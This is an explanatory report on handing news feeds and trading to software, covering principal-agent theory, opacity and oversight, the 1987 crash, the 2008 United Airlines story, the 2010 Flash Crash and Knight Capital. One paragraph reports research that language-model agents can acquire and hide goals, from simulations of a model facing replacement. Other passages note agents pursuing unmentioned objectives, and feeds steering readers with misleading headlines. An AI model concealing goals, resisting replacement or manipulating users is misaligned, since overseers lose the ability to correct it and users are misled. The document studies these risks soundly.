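# Handing news selection and trading to autonomous systems, and explaining what those systems do

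## What is handed over, who oversees it, and what counts as an explanation

Software now does much of the work of choosing which news and posts a person sees, and of buying and selling in financial markets, two jobs that people used to do by judgement. The change started in markets in the 1980s and came to news later, when people began to read it on platforms that arrange it separately for each reader. An editor who buried a story or a trader who lost a fortune could be asked why. When software makes the decision, there is nobody to ask, so a good deal of research, regulation and engineering has gone into finding other ways to explain it.

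A feed is the list of posts or news items that software selects and orders for one reader, and a ranking system is the software that scores the candidate items. A trading algorithm chooses or executes orders in a market. Delegation means letting such a system choose or act on someone's behalf without approval of each step. An overseer is anyone entitled to check the system: the operator, the firm's risk staff, a regulator, an outside researcher, or a person affected by its output. A system is opaque to an overseer who cannot tell why it did what it did, so the same program can be opaque to everyone except its programmer.

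### A delegate who knows more than the principal

In 1995 the British merchant bank Barings collapsed because Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, had speculated for years without its approval and made increasingly risky trades to recover his losses. ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge*, an article on trading algorithms, opens with the case as an example of a principal-agent problem. A principal (the bank) hands decisions to an agent (Leeson), who has his own interests, in this case bonuses, and knows more about what he is doing than the principal does. Michael Jensen and William Meckling's classic 1976 account of the problem concerns company managers, who act for shareholders but may put themselves first.

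Economists divide the agent's advantage in knowledge into hidden information and hidden action. Hidden information exists before the handover. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a wreck, and a job candidate knows how competent he is. Hidden action comes afterwards, when the employer cannot tell whether the new employee is working or idling. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden action with a gold mine. The owner sees whether the gold is worth $2,000 or $500, but not how hard the miner works. Hard work raises the chance of the rich find from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage, which the model sets at zero, the miner shirks and the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for a rich find gives the miner enough reason to work hard without the owner having to observe the effort, and the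 owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433 (two thirds of $1,900 plus one third of $500).

The terms "principal" and "agent" still work well enough when the agent is a program, but a bonus cannot motivate it. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, note that an algorithm has objectives to optimise but no interests in the human sense, so they use "opportunism" only for cases where its choices differ from what its principal prefers. A designer can still set the numerical target that the program maximises, but this brings back the old problem that the target may leave something out. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system will often push whatever its designers forgot to mention to an extreme value. An agent that runs an online shop might make its profit by dubious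 means, because profit is easier to measure than decency.

Rauba and colleagues go further, arguing that agents built on language models can acquire goals that nobody gave them and conceal those goals. The evidence they describe most fully comes from simulations in which a model learned that it was about to be replaced, so it is unclear how far the claim applies to ordinary use. For most feeds and trading algorithms, it is enough to say that the system's choices can differ from what the principal wants, whatever the cause. Such differences can also develop later, because, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI delegation, notes, an agent can change after it is given a task. A model that retrains on new data may behave differently next month from the one its operator approved.

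Dowding and Taylor use the example of a car mechanic to explain why watching an agent more closely is not a simple solution. The customer hires the mechanic for knowledge that the customer lacks or has no time to use, and a customer who could check every step might as well do the repair. Anyone who delegates therefore has to accept some ignorance of what the agent does.

These systems also usually have more than one principal. Dowding and Taylor call many consumer algorithms "double agents" because they serve both the user and the company that deploys them. A shopping site may steer a customer towards products with a higher markup. Trading firms face a similar difficulty. According to ScienceNordic, they often have teams of developers compete with one another, and managers struggle to keep track of what each team has built.

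### Four steps to a feed, four steps to a trade

Platforms differ in detail, but Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, offer a general model that fits most feeds. The system collects candidates from a large catalogue. For each candidate it predicts the reader's reaction, using signals such as location, time and past behaviour. It turns the predictions into a score, and it puts the items in order of score. In the notation of decision theory, the expected utility of showing item a to a reader in state s is

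EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes s′, P is the predicted probability of each, and U is the value that the designer has attached to it.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the probabilities and weights combine. Suppose a click has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. Post A has a 4% chance of a click and a 0.2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. Post B has a 3% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13 and ranks first. If a reply has a weight of only 1, the order flips (0.042 for A, 0.040 for B). People set the weights, and a model trained on data estimates the probabilities. A full explanation of why B ranked first has to cover both, though only the model is hard to interpret.

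After the reader clicks or doesn't, the system updates its model and the cycle starts again. The system's reward depends only on what the reader does, so Burr and colleagues conclude that it can gain by steering the reader. For example, a misleading headline that gets a click raises the system's utility but may not benefit the reader.

A trading algorithm also works in four steps. It reads data, such as prices and other traders' orders. It forms a signal, an estimate of where a price is heading. It decides what to buy or sell, and how much. Then it sends the order through risk checks, which block anything over a set limit. In what ScienceNordic calls first-generation algorithms, people write all of this as "if... then..." rules. For example, if demand for a stock suddenly rises, the program buys it, then sells seconds or microseconds later if the price has gone up. The gain on each trade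 is tiny, so the program makes thousands of trades a minute. By some estimates, fully automated algorithms send 99% of the orders in certain markets, though that figure is hard to calculate and counts orders rather than completed trades.

Since the mid-2010s, a growing number of firms have used machine learning to find trading strategies. People still choose the architecture and clean the data, but the program determines what to trade and when. *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* (2022) describes a lack of insight into how and why some of these systems produce their trading rules. The University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), which announces a book by Christian Borch on such firms, calls the systems increasingly opaque "even to their designers".

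News feeds have no obvious equivalent to the risk check in trading. A firm can set a maximum order size as a number, and a machine can enforce it. To set a comparable limit on a feed, someone would first have to define the harm and then measure it before the reader sees the item.

### The overseers and their questions

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that demands for explanation seldom specify who should be given what knowledge. This criticism is fair, because overseers ask different questions, and a good answer for one may be useless to another.

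People affected by an automated system usually ask why it produced a particular output. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) describes the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison, citing scores from a program called COMPAS that rated his risk of reoffending. The company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could question how the scores were produced. A reader who wonders why a post appeared, or a risk officer looking at one strange order, also wants an explanation of a particular output.

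Outside researchers and regulators more often ask how the system behaves in general. Kroll recounts that the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS this way and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. This important finding would not have told Loomis where his own score came from.

People may also want to know what would have changed a result. A publisher may ask whether another headline would have lifted a story, and a trading firm whether a lower limit would have stopped an order. A correct answer can expose a serious flaw in the system. Kroll imagines a lending model that has learned to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes. "Wear a better suit" would correctly describe how to change the model's output, but it would also be an excellent reason to reject the model, since clothes don't make anyone creditworthy.

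A regulator or a court will also want to know who is answerable. It will need a name and a record of who approved what, and a diagram of the model will be little help. The common law already obliges a human agent to tell the principal material facts that the agent knows or should know. Kolt thinks it reasonable to ask the same of an AI agent, but nobody has settled how to establish what such a system "knows" or whether it reports that knowledge accurately.

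### Where opacity comes from

Discussions of opacity usually start from a classification that Jenna Burrell published in 2016 and that Dowding and Taylor restate in principal-agent terms. Some opacity is deliberate, as when a company hides its algorithm from competitors or from spammers who would game it. Some comes from lack of expertise, since most people could not read the code even if it were public. The rest comes from the scale and form of learned models, which even experts cannot follow. Dowding and Taylor give the example of an early ChatGPT, which performed some 175 billion calculations to choose each next word. An engineer could in principle follow them one by one, but only by redoing the machine's work by hand. The patterns a model uses may also be unlike the ones people use. A film recommender might track pictures of flames and smoke when the viewer believes she is choosing action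 films.

Chesterman proposes a different remedy for each source of opacity. A court can order a company to disclose a secret, and experts can interpret a system that is merely complicated. For models that are opaque by nature, he sees three options: developing new forms of explanation, accepting that some decisions will go unexplained, or refusing to let machines make those decisions.

In financial markets, the interaction of many systems is a fourth source of opacity, in addition to Burrell's three. Explaining the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, meant explaining how many traders' programs behaved together. Someone with the full code of any one program, and the skill to read it, could still have been unable to explain the crash. The same problem can arise within a single firm. ScienceNordic reports that algorithms from different teams may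 trade with and against each other, at a loss and sometimes illegally. None of Chesterman's three remedies is aimed at this problem. The overseer needs records from all the systems involved, timed by a common clock, and usually no single party holds them.

### Explaining, predicting and controlling

People often ask for an explanation of a system when they want to predict or control it instead. Explaining a system means saying what produced its output, predicting it means knowing what it will do next, and controlling it means being able to stop or limit it. Each is possible without the others.

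Prediction can be useful without explanation. Chesterman observes that regulators approve drugs based on clinical trials even when nobody knows quite how the drugs work. But predictions can become less reliable when conditions change. The film recommender that tracks flames and smoke may predict a viewer's choices very well within one catalogue. Dowding and Taylor argue that its choices may drift away from hers when it is given a new range of films, because it never used her reasons for choosing. An explanation of how it chooses would have revealed that risk in advance, unlike a record of its past accuracy.

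Control is also possible without understanding. A cap on how much an algorithm may invest works whether or not anyone can interpret the model. ScienceNordic objects that it is hard to choose the right controls for a system whose reasons are unknown, and concludes that satisfactory regulation of markets must wait until researchers can explain neural networks completely. The objection is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. A firm can cap its losses on a strategy it doesn't understand, just as Leeson's bank could have capped his without knowing what he was thinking. But the cap doesn't show whether the strategy is legal or how it affects everyone else in the market.

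Speed is the harder problem for control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Kolt quotes, warned that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene before the action is complete, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. A human who may override an algorithm has little power to do so if it trades in microseconds. Even when there is time, an override doesn't always help. Dowding and Taylor cite one study in which doctors and software together classified suspected skin cancers better than either did alone, and another in which people who could overrule a lie-detecting program made its results worse.

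### Kroll's objection

Kroll thinks that talk of black boxes excuses the people in charge too easily. Somebody built the software for a purpose and judged it fit for that purpose, and so must have had reasons, which an overseer can demand to see. The overseer can ask what the requirements were, who set them, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice. Kroll calls this understanding a system intensionally, through its design. Where the design documents are unavailable, an overseer can study the system extensionally, by measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes, as ProPublica did. An operator who can offer neither kind of evidence cannot blame the system for being mysterious, and Kroll calls deploying inadequate technology malpractice. On this view, opacity comes from the power to withhold information. Complexity is no excuse,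 because aircraft are complex too and their makers still give robust guarantees of safety.

Much of this argument is right. It moves the burden of proof to the operator, and it explains why a firm can be obliged to account for a model that none of its engineers can interpret. Kroll grants that the mechanisms of learned models are generally hard to understand, but he replies that the mechanism is often the wrong thing to ask about.

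In Kroll's own example of online advertising, it is hard to say why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, yet companies keep these systems running because they are profitable and hit their targets for clicks and engagement. Meeting those targets shows only that a system is fit for the company's purpose. The reader of a feed is also a principal, and nobody has verified the system on the reader's behalf. Kroll would say that overseers should contest the purpose, and he wants designers to consult the people affected, but he does not say who can compel a company to adopt a different purpose.

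The argument also offers little to someone in Loomis's position. Kroll rejects an individual right to explanation as a remedy for opacity because it does not give people real understanding or address group effects such as discrimination. He may be right, but Chesterman argues that the legitimacy of some decisions depends on the process as much as on the result. Proof that a scoring tool is well validated on average does not give a defendant reasons he can dispute.

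Interaction among systems is even harder for Kroll's view, which assumes that someone is in control. He admits that designers cannot foresee everything their products will encounter, and recommends outside experts, impact assessments and repeated review. When one company runs one system, it is clear who should act on these recommendations. But nobody chose to deploy the combined behaviour of a market's algorithms or certified it as fit for any purpose. Kroll also demands that systems be reproducible. A firm can rerun its own program on recorded data, but it cannot rerun the market, because the other participants would have reacted to any change.

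Kroll acknowledges two further gaps. Overseers may have all the data they need and fail to act on it, which leaves the system as unaccountable as before. A charge of malpractice also requires a standard of care, and when Kroll wrote in 2018, what counts as sufficiently responsible conduct for those who run such software was "almost entirely unexplored".

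## Simple rules, sudden crashes and the search for causes, 1987 to 2010

A trading rule simple enough to work by hand can still have effects that its users do not foresee. The best-known early case is portfolio insurance, which pension funds and other large investors took up in the 1980s to limit their losses. The investor uses a formula to decide how many shares to sell as the market falls and how many to buy as it rises. Despite the name, no insurer pays for any losses.

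### A formula that sells into a fall

Perold and Sharpe, in *Dynamic Strategies for Asset Allocation*, compare four explicit rules for adjusting a portfolio as prices change. The version of portfolio insurance that is easiest to work through is the constant-proportion rule, which Khuman, Maringer and Constantinou credit to Perold in 1986 and to Black and Jones in 1987. The investor chooses a floor, below which wealth should not fall, and a multiplier, which Kalife and Mouti (2017) put at between three and six in most contracts. Then

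shares = multiplier × (wealth − floor)

and the rest of the money goes into something safe.

An investor with wealth of 100, a floor of 80 and a multiplier of 4 has a cushion of 20 above the floor, and so holds 80 in shares. If share prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth 72 and total wealth is 92. The cushion is now 12, so the investor can hold only 48 in shares and has to sell 24.

The same steps work for any numbers. If the cushion is C, the multiplier is m and prices fall by a fraction f, the investor starts with mC in shares and loses mCf. The holding is now mC(1 − f) and the target is m(C − mCf), so the investor sells the difference, (m − 1) × mCf, which is m − 1 times the loss. With a multiplier of 4, the investor sells three dollars of shares for each dollar lost, and a 25% fall in prices before the investor can trade wipes out the cushion.

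The calculation assumes that an investor's own trades don't move the share price, which is reasonable for one small investor. When many investors follow the formula at once, their sales lower the price, the lower price reduces their wealth, and the formula calls for more sales. Suppose each dollar of their combined selling lowers the value of the shares they still hold by x dollars. With a multiplier of 4, each round of selling is then 3x times the size of the last. The rounds get smaller and the selling dies out if x is below one third, but they grow until the cushions run out if x is above one third. The formula does not include x, which depends on how many others use similar formulas and on who is willing to buy.

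Finding enough buyers is hard. Under the constant mix, another rule that Perold and Sharpe examine, the investor keeps a fixed percentage of the portfolio in shares. An investor who starts with 80 of 100 in shares has 72 in shares and 92 in total after the same 10% fall. Returning to 80% means holding 73.6 in shares, so the investor buys 1.6. It would take fifteen such investors to absorb the 24 that one portfolio insurer sells.

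### What the insurers sold in October 1987

The firms that sold portfolio insurance in 1987 mostly derived their formulas from stock option theory, but the results were similar. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which Nicholas Brady chaired, a typical model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall. Such programs covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, a total that had more than quadrupled that year. The promise of being able to sell quickly had encouraged pension funds to buy more shares during the boom.

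Most of these programs sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a whole share index, instead of shares because futures were quicker and cheaper to trade. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between two markets, then bought the cheap futures in Chicago and sold the matching shares in New York. A program could therefore push down share prices even if it had no access to its client's shares.

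The fall began on Wednesday 14 October 1987 with bad news about the US trade deficit and a proposed tax on takeovers. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. Portfolio insurers had completed less than $4 billion of sales, although their formulas required at least $12 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could do the same calculations, since a rule that its user understands can often be understood by others too. Some sold ahead of the insurers, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

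On Monday 19 October the insurers sold almost $400 million of futures in the first half hour. Many New York shares had not yet opened, so the published index still contained Friday's prices for them. Futures looked very cheap compared with this stale index. Arbitrageurs sold shares, planning to buy futures later at a profit, and then found that the shares had opened far below the prices in the index. Around 10:50 a.m. they rushed to buy futures, and the market rallied for an hour.

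The insurers' selling overwhelmed the rally. Between 11:40 a.m. and 2 p.m. they sold about $1.3 billion in futures and $900 million in shares, while the Dow Jones index fell from 2,140 to 1,950. One institution sold baskets of shares in 13 waves of nearly $100 million each. After 2 p.m. the New York exchange's automated order system was running too late for arbitrage, and some arbitrageurs gave up. This reduced selling in the share market but left the futures market with fewer buyers. Futures fell far below the value of the underlying shares, which made the shares look expensive and deterred buyers there too. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes and closed down 508 points, or 22.6%. The insurers' sales, though large, were a small fraction of what their formulas required.

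The evidence that portfolio insurance caused the crash was mixed. Using records of individual transactions, the task force showed that the insurers' sales often coincided with the steepest falls. These sales accounted for more than 40% of the day's futures volume, excluding trades by market makers (dealers who stand ready to buy and sell). In New York, however, three insurers accounted for just under $2 billion of nearly $21 billion in sales. London had also fallen 10% by midday there, before New York opened. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, attributed the crash to a mixture of economic, political, psychological and trading factors in *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988).

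A trading halt the next day came closer to an experiment. At 12:15 p.m. on Tuesday the Chicago exchange suspended trading in index futures, which shut most of the insurers out of the market. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed just after 1 p.m., the insurers started selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This is good evidence that the futures market was dragging share prices down, but weaker evidence that the formulas were to blame, because during the suspension investors also couldn't see futures trading at an alarmingly large discount or buy them instead of shares. The task force recommended coordinated trading halts for future emergencies.

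### An old story with a new date

On Monday 8 September 2008, prices again moved on stale information, this time from a newspaper's website. The Chicago Tribune had reported the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company in December 2002. The article stayed in the searchable archive of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper with the same owner, Tribune. Late on the previous Saturday night, a link to it appeared in the Sun-Sentinel's list of most-viewed business stories. Tribune said a single visit may have been enough to put it there (Los Angeles Times, 2008).

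*Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008), a post from Google's news team, lists the next steps with times to the second. Google's crawler, the program that looks for new pages, visited the business section at 10:17:35 p.m. Pacific time and found no such link. At 10:36:38 it found one, and 19 seconds later it fetched the article. The article itself had no date, but the page around it was dated 7 September 2008. Google News indexed the article as new, and three minutes later a reader clicked through to it.

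The story did no visible harm for another day and a half. On Monday morning a reporter at Income Securities Advisors, a Florida investment newsletter, found it during a routine web search for "bankruptcy 2008". According to a Tribune report quoted by Talking Biz News, the newsletter posted the story to the Bloomberg financial news service at 10:53 a.m., and the shares had shown no discernible reaction before then. A later Los Angeles Times article, *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, puts the posting at about 11 a.m. Pacific time. That cannot be right if United had denied the report by late morning in New York, as Elfenbein (2008) recounts in *United Shares Plummet on Six-Year Old Story*.

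United's share price fell from nearly $12.50 to $3, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Single Web Hit Led to UAL Glitch, Tribune Says*. The Los Angeles Times' *United's shares plunge 76% on bogus bankruptcy report* (2008) reports that the shares traded sharply lower for about 13 minutes before a 90-minute halt. Bloomberg's headline was wrong for only four minutes. Some screens showed a price of one cent, which Elfenbein explains as a default value that appeared after the halt. The shares recovered most of their loss, but Nasdaq let the trades stand, so investors who had sold on the false news could not undo their sales. None of these accounts establishes how much of the selling came from programs and how much from people.

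Tribune and Google disagreed over who was at fault. In a statement that BoredwLife (2008) copied to an airline pilots' forum under the title *Tribune Findings on United Airlines Story From December 2002*, Tribune argued that it had published nothing new and that the article's web address had not changed. It said Google's crawler had visited the article many times before, including the previous week, and that Google had supplied the false date. Google replied that its news service had first reached the story through the most-viewed list, and that the Sun-Sentinel's page displayed a current date.

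Most of the two companies' accounts are compatible. A company can crawl a page for its general search engine before its news service picks it up. The page did display a fresh date, and according to Cohen's own chronology, Google also filed the article under the date of the crawl, as Tribune complained. The companies directly contradicted each other only on whether Tribune had asked Google months before to stop using the crawler on its newspapers' sites. Tribune said it had, and a Google spokesman denied it.

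The companies disagreed about who should have checked the date, so their timestamps could not settle who was to blame. The most-viewed list counted visits, the crawler followed new links, and the search returned pages containing the search terms. Each program did more or less what its designers intended. Tribune's best argument was that nobody who passed the story on seemed to have read it, since the text and the readers' comments beneath it were clearly from 2002.

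In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Reading the post would not have helped traders spot that it was false, because it came from the agency's real account. US share prices fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes. In April 2025, a false headline that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs spread from social media to financial television. US shares rose by several percent before a White House denial reversed most of the gain. Two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause on many of the tariffs, and anyone who had bought on the false report and still held the shares made a profit.

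### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

On 6 May 2010, investors were already worried about Greek debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%. The crash that followed involved no false story. It began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Standing offers to buy it had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. These figures come from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces much of the report's summary.

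At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Its target would be about 900 contracts if traders had exchanged 10,000 in the previous minute, and 2,700 if they had exchanged 30,000.

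This rule is even simpler than portfolio insurance and has a similar weakness. Selling more when the market is busy helps a trader avoid moving the price, as long as high volume means there are many buyers. But volume counts every trade, so two dealers who pass the same contract back and forth ten times add ten trades, even though neither wants to keep it.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They built a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally carry, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the total volume. The fund's program responded to the rising volume by selling faster. The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes, and arbitrageurs spread the fall to the share market by buying futures and selling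 shares, as their predecessors had done in 1987.

At 2:45:13 the fast traders began buying contracts from one another and reselling them. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The staffs called this a "hot-potato" effect. Standing offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

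At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The timing of the recovery is consistent with the pause having helped, as it is for the futures suspension in 1987, but one episode is not enough to tell whether buyers would have returned anyway.

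Individual shares went on falling. Many dealers' programs had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and the people in charge had to decide whether to restart them. Some dealers withdrew altogether. Exchanges required dealers to keep quoting prices to buy and sell, so they had left token quotes at absurd levels that nobody expected to use. With no other offers left, orders to trade at any price were filled at these quotes, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 p.m. levels, which had not been done for United's sellers in 2008.

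### Four explanations

The regulators' staffs issued a preliminary report on 18 May 2010. It contained six working hypotheses and, as Compliance Week reported, no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism. The final report followed on 30 September. ThinkAdvisor's *Schapiro, Kanjorski Comment on Flash Crash Report* (2010) quotes the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, as saying that the final report "identifies what happened". According to the report's title page, however, the two commissions had expressed no view on its conclusions.

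Three other explanations have since received close attention. In 2015, prosecutors in the United States charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. Andrei Kirilenko and his co-authors studied the fast traders in a 2017 paper, and Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the links between markets in a 2019 paper.

| Explanation | Data and method | Main claim about the crash |
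| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulators' staffs (2010) | Exchange records and interviews with trading firms, assembled into a timeline | A large automated sale in a nervous market set off the fall, and fast traders' reactions made it worse |
| Kirilenko and co-authors (2017) | E-Mini trades by account for 3 to 6 May, comparing the crash with the three days before | Fast traders did not start the fall, but their usual way of trading deepened it |
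| Case against Sarao (2015 to 2016) | His orders, cancellations and correspondence, as evidence of intent | His deceptive sell orders contributed to an imbalance in the market |
| Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) | The large seller's trades and detailed prices in linked markets | Arbitrage between the E-Mini and the share market broke down, leaving the E-Mini short of buyers |

Waddell & Reed rejected the leading role the staffs had given it. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes the firm's statement that its sales were about 1% of the day's volume, and that it believed it was one of some 250 firms trading as the market fell. Comparing the sales with the whole day's volume makes them look small, since the order took only 20 minutes. The $4.1 billion order was also larger than all the standing offers to buy when it began.

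The staffs' own figures offer the firm a better defence. It had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, while all sellers of its type together had sold more than 80,000 net. It sold the remaining 40,000 or so between 2:45 and 2:51, when prices were rising for most of the time. Because the firm was selling during both the crash and the recovery, its order cannot fully explain what happened. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry were unconvinced by the official account.

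Kirilenko and his co-authors worked from the futures regulator's records, as the staffs did, and the two groups largely agree about who traded what but differ in emphasis. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides by Kirilenko and his co-authors, states flatly that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. The evidence is that these traders behaved on 6 May as they had on the three days before, trading high volumes and keeping their holdings small. More than 80% of the US financial advisers in a June 2010 survey had taken a different view, naming overreliance on computers and fast trading as the main contributor to the day's volatility.

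This comparison can show that a change in fast traders' behaviour did not start the crash, but it cannot show that the crash would have happened without them. A portfolio insurer could also have said on 19 October 1987 that its behaviour had not changed, because it was using the same formula as the week before. Fast traders who refuse to hold more than a few thousand contracts may be harmful when everyone else wants to sell, even if they are harmless on a calm day. The staffs could therefore be right that fast traders made things worse, even if those traders did nothing unusual.

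The case against Sarao concerned spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He used a program that placed large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they were unlikely to trade. According to prosecutors, these orders at times made up between a fifth and nearly a third of the visible sell orders in the E-Mini on 6 May. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

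Sarao's guilty plea established that he had spoofed the market, but not that he had caused the crash. He switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall, and he used it on many other days without a crash. His orders may have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon and left the market thinner when the fund started selling. That would make him a contributor to the crash rather than its only cause, which is consistent with the staffs' report.

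Menkveld and Yueshen's account conflicts more directly with the official one. The staffs concluded from interviews with trading firms that arbitrageurs were still buying E-Minis and selling shares in the worst minutes, spreading the decline from futures to shares. Menkveld and Yueshen find that this arbitrage had broken down before the E-Mini reached its low, so buyers of shares could no longer help support the futures price.

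The disagreement is partly one of degree, since the staffs also suspected that arbitrageurs had been unable or unwilling to buy enough. The events of 1987 suggest that both accounts could be right about different moments. Arbitrage carried the selling from futures to shares for most of that Monday, and when it failed in the afternoon, both markets fell faster. In 2010 the same sequence would have had to fit into a few minutes. The staffs found overall falls of more than 5% in the E-Mini and more than 6% in a matching share fund, but these figures cannot settle the disagreement because they cover four and a half minutes and conceal gaps that last a few seconds.

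### What the trading records could not show

Investigators had a record of every E-Mini trade, including the accounts on both sides, but still could not agree on the cause. Nobody can rerun a market, so the closest thing to a test in the staffs' report is a comparison with an earlier sale by the same fund, in which the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. For that sale, the fund combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account as well as volume. On 6 May, it used the 9% rule instead, and the market was already under strain. Even detailed trade records cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of the worse market conditions.

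The records also don't show why traders acted. A sell order that a trader cancels after a change of mind looks the same as one the trader never meant to fill, so prosecutors also had to examine Sarao's correspondence, including his requests to the people who built his software. The instructions in the fund's program were clear, but officials could only speculate about why the firm had chosen to sell so much so quickly.

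Decisions not to trade were even harder to study. Prices collapsed partly because buyers stayed away, but a trading record contains no entry for a dealer who decides to do nothing, so the staffs had to ask the many firms that had withdrawn why they did so. Some had worried that their price data were wrong, or that the exchanges would later cancel one side of their trades and leave them with the other. Several had seen almost everything fall at once and feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

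## Limits, tests and records for trading algorithms, 2010 to 2018

Investigators never agreed on what caused the Flash Crash of 2010, but they traced the next famous trading accident to a single server at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account is the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

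### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight rewrote part of the program for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using this function in 2003 but left it on its servers. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg once it had completed the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

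Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on them. The trading also affected other investors, as the prices of 37 stocks moved by over 10% while Knight made more than half of all trades in them by volume.

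Between about 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". These could have warned staff of the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no program enforced it, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Engineers looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

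The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident. That is probably true, but a firm can't write a procedure for every mistake its engineers might make. An automatic limit would have contained the damage whatever the cause. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, to a total of $6.65 billion. At that rate, a $100 million limit would have stopped the program in about 40 seconds, long before anyone understood what was wrong.

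### Limits on orders before they leave

US law already required such a limit. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and its main provisions took effect in July 2011. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

The federal rule *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to have controls that reject certain orders before they reach an exchange. The controls must reject an order that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject an order that looks like a mistake because its price or size is out of range or because it duplicates another.

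Some of Knight's trading groups had capital limits that counted only the shares already bought, not the orders still waiting in the market. Suppose a broker sets itself a limit of $50 million (the numbers are invented), holds $40 million of shares and has another $7 million of orders waiting. A new order for $5 million could take the total to $52 million, so software that counts the waiting orders rejects it. If the software counted only the shares, it would let the order through.

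To catch a runaway program, a firm has to count orders over a period or compare what goes into the program with what comes out. Checking orders one at a time is not enough. Knight limited the price of each order to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but a runaway program that sends ordinary orders at ordinary prices can pass that check. SMARS had no control that would have detected millions of orders coming out when only 212 had gone in.

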